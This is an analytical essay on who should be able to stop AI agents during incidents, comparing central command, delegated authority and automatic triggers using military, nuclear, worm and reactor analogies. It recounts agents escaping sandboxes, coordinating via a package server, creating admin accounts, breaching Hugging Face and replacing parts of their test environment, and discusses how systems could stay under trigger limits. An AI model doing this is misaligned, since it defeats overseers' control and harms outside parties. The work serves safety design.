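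Even this speed takes extensive preparation. A military aide with the war plans is always near the president, the plans include a one-page summary of the main options, and the launch order is shorter than a tweet. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's authority. By contrast, the players in the RAND exercises had no agreed plan to choose from.

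*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that in exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, the call with the president often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the general who gives the briefing. In some high-threat situations, the briefing may last only 30 seconds, with six minutes or less to decide. Blair argues that this pushes a president towards launching, because everyone on the call expects approval. A central authority's overview of the situation is less valuable when there is no time to use it.

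Concentrating power at the top also gives no protection from a bad decision there. CFR's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that reform proposals now focus on preventing an unwise first strike, since safeguards against an unauthorised one are already in place. Several experts would relieve the time pressure while leaving the decision with the president. Feaver thinks systems that give leaders more time to decide are among the wisest investments available, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal to let the president order a delayed response during an attack. These measures would address the timing condition by extending the deadline rather than shortening the chain of command.

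### The bottleneck

Presidents have very rarely had to consider a nuclear response, but the head of incident response at an AI company might have to make decisions every day. If one in a thousand of the roughly 30,000 agents at work inside Anthropic raised a serious alert each day, one person would have 30 decisions to make, which would take 15 hours at half an hour each. The alerts would also come in bursts, because hundreds of agents that share a message board can start doing the same dangerous thing within hours. The queue would therefore be longest when a delay did the most harm.

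The person in charge may be asleep or on a plane. A rota of deputies deals with much of this problem, provided that each deputy has full authority to decide and has kept up with recent incidents. As a further safeguard, OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

Tight control can have a less obvious drawback, which Feaver calls the "paradox of control". The more that commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or understand. Something similar could happen at an AI company. If reporting an odd result meant pausing a training run for two days while a committee considered it, some researchers would probably decide that the result wasn't odd enough to report. The central authority would then lose the overview it was set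 up to have. Microsoft advises making sure that nobody suffers for raising a false alarm, because a late report can do much more harm than an unnecessary one.

Defenders of central authority can reply that most stops don't need a central decision. Gruetzemacher reserves his escalation ladder for an AI that adapts to resist human control, and thinks the state would need an approval process for using it, similar to those for national security. The harshest measures include cutting off electricity, which he warns could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. For accidents in which no AI is working against human control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, which companies could install now with little political difficulty.

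This reply is sound but limited. A company can restart a test in an afternoon, but nobody can undo the deaths that a long power cut would cause, so it makes sense to require much more authority to cut the power than to stop a test. OpenAI's plan already partly follows this division. The responders it pages about a severe alert may end an experiment themselves, and the 30-minute limit mentioned earlier applies to them. A company can therefore centralise its information and rules while leaving the first stop to people nearby.

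A central authority still depends on someone to judge how serious an incident is, usually at the start, when the least is known. If the on-call engineer classes it as minor, the authority never hears of it. An incident that needs one of the most severe measures may well move too fast for a long approval process. Preparing the options in advance would help, as it does in the nuclear case, but only if someone has foreseen roughly what the incident would look like.

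### What a centre would have needed on 27 June

The on-call staff who investigated the network scan on 27 June knew that it came from ExploitGym and that agents were using the package server as a message board. A central authority given only this information could easily have agreed with them that the test should continue, because agents in a hacking test are expected to hack.

The board's history would have made that explanation much less convincing. The first note on it was a request for a missing protein database file, which has nothing to do with hacking, and agents had already used the same server to reach the open internet in May. A central authority with this information would have known that the agents' isolation had already failed once and that the behaviour had spread beyond a single test.

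It would also have needed someone to check the server itself. Agents had created two accounts with administrator powers there on the evening of 26 June, at 20:28 and 20:37. Responders found an account of this kind on 5 July while investigating the crash, so they could probably have found one eight days earlier if anyone had asked them to look. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for what a stop would cost, but it briefly suspended its cyber tests in early July, so it could evidently bear a pause of a few days.

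Speed would hardly have mattered, because a committee that met only once a week could have discussed the alert before the server crashed on 4 July, and again before the break-in a week later. The committee needed to receive the alert, and OpenAI's planned list of triggers might have ensured that it did. The list covers unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. The on-call staff had already identified the message board correctly, so they would only have had to match it to an entry on the list, without judging how important it was.

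The same facts would have been just as useful to the on-call staff, though. The staff advised that a stop wasn't required, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that they wanted to stop the test but lacked permission. If they had known about the events of May, they might have given the opposite advice that same day. A central authority could bring such reports together, but a shared incident log that every responder had to check might have done so too.

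## The case for letting the people nearest the system stop it

If a shared log can give on-call staff the same facts as a committee, the company could also give them the power to act on those facts. The staff are awake and already looking at the evidence, and they don't have to brief a director first. The company loses the director's wider view, so the case for delegation depends on how well people can act on a superior's behalf without asking.

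### Mission command

Armies have long faced this problem. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers realised that field commanders often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the modern practice of leaving decisions to subordinate commanders to the debate that followed. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, trusted no plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also warned that a commander who keeps intervening ends up with more of other people's work than he can do. German regulations adopted the practice in 1888.

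Under mission command, a superior states the aim in a "commander's intent" and lets subordinates choose the means. The intent may cover the purpose of the operation, the key tasks the whole force must perform, and the end state (the conditions that should exist when the operation is over). Commanders write it themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. It also sets the limits within which those soldiers may act on their own initiative.

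When the situation changes, subordinates should report it and recommend a response if there is time. If they can't reach their commander, or the opportunity would pass before he answered, they must act. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, the U.S. Army wants them to act, provided they stay within their commander's intent. A 1941 manual warned every soldier that inaction would bring harsher censure than an error of judgement.

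In an invented example, an AI company could write an intent for a hacking test. The purpose is to measure how well agents find software flaws. The key tasks are to run each agent on its problem, keep it inside its sandbox and record what it does. The end state is a set of scores, with nothing outside the sandboxes altered. If an engineer who had read this saw agents scanning the internal network, she wouldn't have to work out whether scanning is normal in a hacking test. The agents would be outside their sandboxes, so the test would already have failed by the standard in the intent, and she could stop it.

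Defenders of mission command argue that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with them all if he did. Martin van Creveld made the best-known historical case for this view in *Command in War* (1985). He argued that commanders never have all the information they need, so an army must either gather and process more of it at the centre or organise itself so that each part can do its job with less. He favoured the second. On the Somme in 1916, British troops followed a detailed plan from headquarters, which lost touch with them soon after they left their trenches. In Vietnam, American headquarters had helicopters, computers and excellent radios, and collected more reports than they could absorb.

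OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response follows the first of van Creveld's strategies, and delegated authority follows the second. His examples are persuasive about how headquarters get overwhelmed, but they are weaker evidence that delegation wins battles. Armies that delegated well also tended to have better-trained officers, and historians can't vary one without the other.

Mission command also addresses the worry that nobody is accountable when many people can stop the system. In the U.S. Army, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. A company that copied this rule would hold the head of research responsible for the engineer's decision, including a decision to do nothing.

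Under the Army's doctrine, commanders should keep tighter control when several units must coordinate closely, as in a landing by air, and when the risk is high, the law is unclear or the subordinates are poorly trained. By those criteria, the engineer on call should have the power to pause a single test, which requires little coordination, but perhaps not to take down a server that dozens of teams depend on, which requires a lot.

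Armies have found it easier to write mission command into doctrine than to practice it. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) finds that existing culture often hindered the American, British and Israeli armies' attempts to adopt it. General Townsend, who was in charge of U.S. Army training, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead. A company could make the same mistake by telling engineers that they may stop any run and then questioning every stop at length.

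### Do subordinates do what the commander meant?

Lawrence Shattuck, an American lieutenant colonel, tested the central assumption in an experiment and describes the results in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) addresses the same problem for researchers.

Four active-duty battalions took part, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. They had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent, and the company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. An investigator then gave each company commander two reports of unexpected events. In the first, the enemy had blocked the company's specific mission, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the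 second, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information to guide a response to both. Each battalion commander had already told the investigator what he expected his company commanders to do, and he then judged whether their answers matched.

The company commander's answer matched what the battalion commander expected in 17 of 32 cases, or 53 per cent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In three more, the answer was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". If these six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 11 in 32, or 34 per cent.

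The sample is only 32 cases. Even if they were independent, which they weren't, the true rate behind the 53 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 69 per cent. The experiment also measured only agreement with the commander's wishes. Nobody fought the battle, so some of the subordinates who departed from those wishes may have had the better idea.

Still, a match rate of about half is poor for people who had spent a week studying the order. The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and longer service didn't seem to help. The successful commanders worked differently from those who failed. They looked up the intent statement, established where friendly and enemy forces were, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent. A few refused to act until they had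 more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission even when something on a neighbouring part of the battlefield put the whole battalion's aim at risk.

Some intent statements are also badly written. Shattuck's article, reposted by the wildfire training school Colorado Firecamp, describes a commander who was proud of his statement although most of it told each unit what to do. Subordinates who couldn't carry out those tasks would have failed to meet his intent, whatever else they achieved. A company's list of behaviours that staff must report could have the same defect if engineers came to treat anything not on the list as acceptable.

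The match rate probably understates how well delegated stops could work. A company commander in the experiment could combine moving, waiting, attacking and supporting a neighbour in many ways, and his superior had one of them in mind. An engineer facing an alert mostly chooses between pausing and continuing. A superior who wants a pause in all doubtful cases can say so in one sentence, which there are far fewer ways to misunderstand. But stating the aim clearly didn't prevent the refusal to act without more information, which would be just as harmful in an AI incident.

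### Nuclear weapons under Eisenhower

Presidents have delegated even the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the United States now reserves more strictly for the president than any other. In May 1957, Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use them in certain emergencies without his approval. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the detailed instructions that followed. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad, when there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. Those with the authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands.

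Eisenhower put conditions on commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. It lasted only until a commander could communicate with the president or his successor. Commanders couldn't pass it down to subordinates without presidential approval, and Eisenhower thought that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a February 1957 draft that limited the weapons to the number and size necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

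Commanders also had more freedom to act where a mistake could do less harm. According to a 1964 White House summary published by the National Security Archive, they could fire without consultation only at military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. In other cases they had to "make every effort" to reach the president first. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas but not the United States, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but couldn't automatically strike Soviet territory. Kennedy and Johnson kept much the same rules.

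No commander ever used this authority, so the episode can't show how well people exercise it. But three presidents accepted the risk of granting it because the chain of command might fail at the critical moment. It is much easier to justify trusting an engineer to pause a test, because a mistaken pause only loses some computing time, while a commander who fired by mistake could have started a nuclear war. The engineer also needs fewer conditions, though two of Eisenhower's would still suit her: a duty to report at once, and a time limit after which someone more senior takes over.

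### The flight deck

High-reliability organisations may be a closer comparison to most engineers' workplaces than a battlefield is. Researchers use the term for organisations that do dangerous work quickly and very rarely have a serious accident. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report on U.S. Navy aircraft carriers, which their group studied alongside air traffic control and a civilian electricity grid.

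An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations the crew work more like colleagues, and roles and authority can shift as circumstances change. Events on deck can happen too fast for anyone to appeal up the chain, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flight operations in the proper circumstances, without asking a superior. Officers may later review and criticise the decision, but they don't punish the sailor for a wrong call and often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

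The obligation is important. The riders on the escalator in Somerville had the authority to press the button, but they had no duty to press it and no training in noticing when they should. Carrier crews train continually, and many people watch each operation. When an aircraft comes in to land, the crew must set four engines to suit its weight and speed so that the arresting cables stop it safely. Up to a dozen people around the ship may follow these settings over the radio. The experienced ones hardly listen to the words but react at once to any departure from the routine. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the *Enterprise*, requiring about a million individual settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a wrong setting.

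Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions preliminary, and they had no carriers without the rule for comparison. Cross-checking and training may explain more of the safety record than the sailors' right to call a halt does. One ship in their study lost two weeks of its preparation period, and the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher, which suggests the right to stop helps much less without practice.

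The comparison is also weaker for hacking tests, which is a problem for AI companies. Sailors recognise danger as a departure from routine, but routine activity in a hacking test already looks like an attack. Delegation would probably work better in ordinary training runs.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a version of delegated authority after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its August 2026 technical report describes the rules in the part about monitoring agents' written reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiments concerned. If the safety, security and research teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive,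 OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Two further parts were unfinished in August: a system to end a test when nobody answers a page, and a tool to find and halt runs across the company by type of work, agent or test. A responder needs something like this tool because the power to stop tens of thousands of agents is of little use if she has to track them down one by one.

If everyone keeps to the limits, the pause comes within an hour of the monitor raising its concern, plus the time it takes to carry out. That would have been just fast enough even on 11 July. The first data came back from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and the attack intensified sharply at about 06:00. If a monitor had flagged this first data immediately, the deadline for a pause would have been 05:38. By then the agents would have had Hugging Face's credentials on their message board for 34 minutes, but they would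 probably not yet have been downloading private data on a large scale.

A real incident has since tested the response. The incident that Pistillo and colleagues timed appears to be the one on 20 September. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports the same three intervals for that incident in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

| Interval | OpenAI's rule or goal | 20 September |
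|---|---|---|
| Outside access to alert | No published limit | About 15 minutes |
| Alert to the people responsible | Within 30 minutes | Review began after 3 minutes |
| Review to pause | Within 30 minutes, unless staff rule out danger | About 2½ hours |

The staff had the authority to stop the run, but it wasn't stopped quickly. It isn't clear whether they broke the rule, because the published accounts don't say whether this alert was severe enough for the 30-minute limit to apply. They may also have tried to stop the run earlier, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening.

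### Would the page have come in time?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is hard to assess because the company published no data for the estimate and didn't identify the activity that would have set off the page. Agents reached the internet early on 8 July, more than three days before the breach, so a page "more than a day" ahead could have come as late as 10 July, after the agents had spent two days online. OpenAI may have worded its estimate cautiously. Or the monitors might not have treated the first internet access as severe, which would be worrying, since a breach of the sandbox is the sort of event the pager is for.

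There is also no figure for how many other pages the monitors would have sent that week. A monitor that paged staff about every suspicious plan in a hacking test would also have caught the agents in time, but staff would soon have stopped taking it seriously. To support the claim, OpenAI could replay the July records through the monitors, mixed with records of harmless runs, and publish the time of the first page and the number of false ones. It ran a partly similar test on another tool, an automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That is encouraging, but it concerns a different safeguard and provides little information about false alarms.

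The September incident offers mixed evidence. The monitors caught that run quickly, although nobody had studied it beforehand. But Mediafax also reports that OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services in a similar way, and that the monitors hadn't given some of them the severity OpenAI expected. Only the most severe alerts page anyone at night, so an underrated alert could wait until someone checked their notifications.

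### What the default changes

The events of 27 June are the hardest for defenders of delegation to explain. Mission command rests on the belief that the people on the spot understand the situation best. The responders that day had worked out most of what the agents were doing, yet they advised against stopping the test. Giving them more power to stop it wouldn't have helped, because they didn't want it stopped.

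Defenders can reply that OpenAI's new rule changes what responders have to decide. As far as the published record shows, the responders in June were deciding whether they had a reason to stop the test. With no obvious damage and a plausible explanation, they didn't find one. Under a default of pausing, the test stops unless they can establish that the alert was false. The June alert was true, since agents had scanned the network, and knowing which test they came from didn't make the scan harmless. To clear the alert, the responders would have had to show that the agents had done nothing serious to the package server, and a careful check might have turned up the agents' administrator accounts. If they had run out of time first, the test would have stopped anyway.

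The default therefore shifts the burden of proof from the engineer who wants to stop to the people who want to continue. It also makes hesitation safer. The company commanders who wouldn't act without more information left their units where they were. Under OpenAI's rule, a responder who waits for more information ends up pausing the run once the half-hour passes without a conclusive answer.

It does much less for people who are confidently wrong. In some of the cases that OpenAI reviewed after 20 September, an agent had sent requests to an outside service but hadn't got the information it was looking for, and this was taken as a sign that it had failed to reach the outside. Anyone who reasoned this way would have cleared the alert in good faith, well within 30 minutes. The responders of 27 June might have done the same if they had taken "false positive" to mean "what agents do in a hacking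 test". OpenAI could partly fix this by defining a false positive as an alert about something that didn't happen. Explaining why something happened would then not be enough to keep the run going.

The rule also names three teams, which may be its most useful feature. The research team knows what the agents are supposed to be doing, so it may be the quickest to judge their behaviour normal. A security engineer with no stake in the test is more likely to ask what else the agents have touched. OpenAI hasn't said what happens when the teams disagree. The wording suggests a pause, since teams that disagree haven't reached a conclusive answer, but a tired engineer shouldn't have to work that out in the middle of the night.

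## The case for automatic stops with human review afterwards

OpenAI's thirty-minute rule works only if thirty minutes are available. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next, have left people far less time to respond. They are the best evidence that some events are over before anyone can decide what to do. In such cases, a machine would have to stop the system first, and people would review the stop afterwards.

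### Slammer

On Saturday 25 January 2003, just before 05:30 UTC, a worm called Slammer began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many owners hadn't installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) during the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, reaching more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic clogged networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre in Washington state lost its data-entry terminals.

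An earlier worm, Code Red, had infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001 with a doubling time of about 37 minutes. Growing from one machine to $N$ machines with a doubling time of $d$ takes roughly

$$t \approx d \log_2 N$$

For Slammer this means about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes, and for Code Red between 18 and 19 doublings, or 11 hours. Both times are too low, because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, and Slammer's own traffic also slowed its spread. But they show that delay mattered far more with Slammer. In its first minute, waiting 60 seconds multiplied the number of infected machines by about 130 (the range is 80 to 256, given the uncertainty in the doubling time). The same wait added about 2 per cent to the number infected by Code Red.

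In the 90 minutes that the chain of command takes in the invented example at the start, Code Red would have spread from one machine to about five, so the chain could have caught the worm very early if anyone had noticed so few infections. With Slammer, the ten minutes the example allows for detection would have used up all the time available to respond.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, even though it struck on a Saturday. This relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. They concluded that system administrators could not conceivably respond to a threat this fast, and that defences against worms had to be automatic.

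They also point out that Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that little essential traffic needed. If it had spread through the channel that carries web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm, and an automatic block would have done that harm sooner.

### How fast a machine would have to react

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to find out how quickly a defence would have to act. They borrowed a standard model of infectious disease:

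$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta i(1-i), \qquad \beta = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

Here $i$ is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, $r$ is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, and $N$ is the number of vulnerable machines among the $2^{32}$ possible internet addresses. For a worm like Code Red, they assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 tries per second. With these values, each infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes ($1/\beta$) early in the outbreak.

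One study simulated two defences against a computer worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, while content filtering blocks any traffic containing the worm's code. Blacklisting kept the worm below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day if it reacted within 20 minutes. Content filtering achieved the same if it reacted within two hours, because the first infection supplies everything needed to block all the others.

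The 20-minute limit follows from the model. If the defence blocks each infected machine $R$ seconds after its infection, that machine will have infected $\beta R$ others on average. The outbreak dies out if this number is below one, which requires

$$R < \frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{d}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,d$$

A defence that isolates infected machines one at a time has about one and a half times the worm's doubling time to deal with each. For Slammer, that is 12 seconds. For Code Red, it would have been 53 minutes at the measured doubling time. The simulated Code Red worm spread faster than the real one, doubling about every 14 minutes.

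Faster worms shorten both time limits. Moore and colleagues found that to hold a worm making 100 tries per second to a tenth of the vulnerable machines, blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes and filtering within 18. They later give the same 18 minutes for a target of 1 per cent, so that figure is only a rough guide. At 1,000 tries per second, filtering had to work within 2 minutes.

These limits also assume that every machine on the internet takes part. In a more realistic simulation, customers in three quarters of the internet's networks filtered the slower worm after two hours, and it still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected providers filtered it instead, they held it below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through them. But against the worm that made 100 tries per second, even the 100 best-connected providers couldn't keep infections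 below 18 per cent, however fast they reacted, because the worm spread through the 0.3 per cent of routes they didn't cover.

An automatic stop for AI agents would need similar coverage. A fast trigger would have missed the version of the model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July, unless someone had connected the trigger to that version too.

Some attacks are also too fast for automatic reactions. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 simulation in which a worm with a prepared list of targets reached 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. A defence that had to send a warning across the internet would barely have time to send it.

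None of the AI incidents of 2026 came close to these speeds. The agents' attack on Hugging Face on 11 July grew over hours, which is closer to Code Red than to Slammer. An agent also has to run a language model before each step, so it is slower than a worm that fits into a single packet of data. AI incidents could become faster if an agent released a worm, or if many agents acted on each other's output without a person in between. The worms show that some incidents move too fast for people to respond, but the claim that AI agents will cause one is still a forecast.

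### Reactors, power grids and warships

Engineers have long relied on automatic stops where people are too slow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, which is used for training, describes one. Sensors in a nuclear reactor measure quantities such as pressure, and a circuit compares each reading with a preset limit. If a sensor in one part of the cooling system reads more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, its channel signals for a shutdown. The reactor shuts down only if at least two of the four channels signal, so a single broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

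When two channels agree, breakers open and cut the power to the mechanisms that hold the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. Opening either of the two breakers is enough, and each has its own logic circuit. The rods also fall if the equipment holding them fails, and the protection system itself fails to a safe state if it loses power.

Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* explains. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers two planned reactors in Texas, describes switches that operators use to reset and test the system, and interlocks that limit how much of it they can bypass at once. If a plant shuts down after a serious event, the NRC can put it under special oversight, with criteria for its return to normal oversight.

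Power grids have a similar arrangement. If a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz in North America, starts to drop within seconds. To keep the whole grid from collapsing, relays measure the frequency and disconnect a block of customers when it falls below a preset value. If it keeps falling, other relays disconnect more blocks.

Warships carry automatic defences against missiles. A missile flying just above the waves at about the speed of sound may give the crew only a minute or two to respond once it comes over the horizon. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, can search for incoming objects, identify threats from their speed and course, and fire without a further order. The crew supervise it and can stop it from firing, but they have only seconds to notice a mistake. They make their main decision earlier,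 when they switch on the automatic mode. Weapons of this kind can fire by mistake, as American Patriot batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

| System | Trigger | Action | Reset | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Two of four channels pass a preset limit | Control rods fall into the core | Operators reset the system by hand | Setting limits, testing, manual shutdown, restart |
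| Grid relays | Frequency falls below a preset value | Relays disconnect some customers | Operators reconnect them once supply recovers | Choosing the thresholds and who loses power first |
| Phalanx | An object's speed and course threaten the ship | The gun fires | The gun stops after the engagement, but nobody can undo a hit | Switching the mode on and off, holding fire |

Phalanx differs from the other examples because its action is irreversible. Stopping an AI agent is more like tripping a reactor or disconnecting a customer, since people can usually restart what the automatic system stopped. The trigger is harder to copy. Reactor designers know from physics which quantities matter and the safe limits of each, but no gauge measures whether an agent's intentions are dangerous.

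Automatic stops also need maintenance and can fail. In 1983, the owners of Westinghouse reactors proposed changing how often they tested the protection system. The NRC's *Issue 112* predicted that this would cause fewer unnecessary shutdowns, but that the automatic trip would be available slightly less often and more core melts would result from failures to shut down. The NRC's *Issue 115* considered failures of the protection system itself and noted that its separate channels shared a major component. Four channels give less protection than they seem to if the same defect can disable them all, and the same would be true of two AI monitors built on the same language model.

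### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and his escalation ladder for adversarial ones. In an accidental case, AI systems that aren't trying to escape control might still react to one another so quickly that they exhaust a shared resource, such as electricity or the cash in a financial market. A circuit breaker stops this by disconnecting the systems, and people can investigate before reconnecting them.

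An adversary adapts to what people do, so each escalation stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of response into three classes by how much disruption the incident justifies.

| Class | What the incident justifies | Measures for accidents | Measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, required human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying another AI against them |
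| 1 | Substantial limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production |

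Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. He would require extremely strong evidence and the highest political authority for a shutdown on that scale. But he thinks an automatic trigger with a very high threshold might be useful in extreme situations where people can no longer carry out containment themselves. He also suggests that shutdown might have to be the default if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders rested on similar reasoning, but they left the decision to a person. A default based on lost communications would also have to distinguish a hostile AI from an ordinary failure, and the November outages showed how easily people confuse the two.

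His general rule is that a class of measures is justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. This is sensible for slow incidents, but in fast ones a trigger that waits for the damage will fire too late. Suppose a breaker had waited until Slammer had infected 1 per cent of vulnerable machines. Six more doublings, or 51 seconds at its early speed, would have taken it past 60 per cent. A trigger for a fast incident has to respond to a forecast of damage, and forecasts produce more false alarms.

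The framework also requires someone to know whether a loss of control is accidental or adversarial. OpenAI's agents in July looked adversarial, although they were only trying to pass a test, and nobody could have known which it was in the first hour. The distinction matters little for the first stop, since pausing a test is a Class 0 measure either way. It matters a great deal for the reset, because the quick restart that suits a circuit breaker is the wrong response to an adversary. OpenAI's restart on 7 July showed how soon trouble can return. Gruetzemacher partly addresses this by recommending that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone.

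Gruetzemacher acknowledges many of these gaps. He leaves detection out of the framework, calls the boundaries between his classes grey, and says the distinction between circuit breakers and escalating measures needs much more work. He reports no tests, but his examples from reactors, power grids and stock markets show that automatic stops can work where engineers know what to measure. A company could test automatic stops for AI agents by running records of past incidents and harmless work through a proposed trigger, then counting how many incidents it caught in time and how much harmless work it stopped.

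### Triggers that might have worked in July

The published timeline allows a rough check of this. One possible trigger would halt a test whenever a sandboxed agent reached the public internet. It would have fired at 00:06 on 8 July, more than three days before the first data came back from a Hugging Face server. Another would halt a test when an administrator account appeared that no employee had created. It would have fired at 20:28 on 26 June, the evening before the network-scan alert that the on-call staff dismissed.

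Both conditions have yes-or-no answers, so nobody would have had to interpret the agents' behaviour. They would probably also cause few false stops, because neither event should happen in a properly isolated test. On 27 June, people had an innocent explanation for what they saw, but it would not have affected a trigger that only checked for new accounts.

But triggers are easy to choose once the timeline is known. Few people would have thought in May to write one for agents leaving notes on a package server. A trigger on internet access would also have been useless in AISI's exercise, because the agents were allowed online. The institute would have needed a narrower condition, such as traffic through Tor.

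An automatic stop helps most when the alert comes early, as it did on 20 September. Halting the run automatically at that alert would have saved about two and a half hours. But an AI monitor's alert is a judgement, which is less reliable than a count of administrator accounts. OpenAI could halt runs automatically for the clearest violations and leave the doubtful ones to its staff. The planned halt for unanswered pages would serve as a backstop.

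### AI as a responder

AI can also shorten the steps before a decision without making the decision itself. Hugging Face used a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data. The system flagged the July break-in by connecting several of these signals. The company then gave AI agents the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events and had them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

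That is much less time spent on recognition, although the figure is the company's own estimate and the lock-out still took up to 58 hours. Hugging Face doesn't report that an AI ordered any stop.

The company also had trouble getting help from AI. It first sent the attack records to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident.

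The same refusal could disable an automatic stop. If a company relied on an outside model to judge whether an agent's actions were dangerous, the model might decline to read the most dangerous records. Gruetzemacher's rule for circuit breakers, which matches reactor practice, is that a broken mechanism should leave the system disconnected. By that rule, a refusal or a missing answer should count as a reason to stop.

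### Unforeseen and evasive behaviour

The most obvious objection to automatic stops is that a preset trigger catches only what someone foresaw. Reactor designers deal with this by measuring many quantities, so that an accident nobody predicted in detail will still push at least one of them past its limit. AI companies could similarly watch for effects. An agent might reach the internet in a way nobody has discovered, but any such route produces traffic where there should be none. This helps less when the harm comes from permitted actions. An agent that has to send email for its work can send a confidential file to the wrong person without crossing any technical boundary.

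A capable system might also learn where the limit is and stay just below it. Gruetzemacher largely accepts this for an AI that works against its controllers, which is why he wants people to authorise and adapt the response. A limit still has some value against such a system, because staying below it means doing less or working more slowly. But the system must not be able to change the limit. In a reactor, the equipment that runs the plant may receive readings from the protection system but can't send any back. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents replaced parts of their own test environment with versions they controlled, so they could have tampered with any trigger inside it.

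### People out of practice

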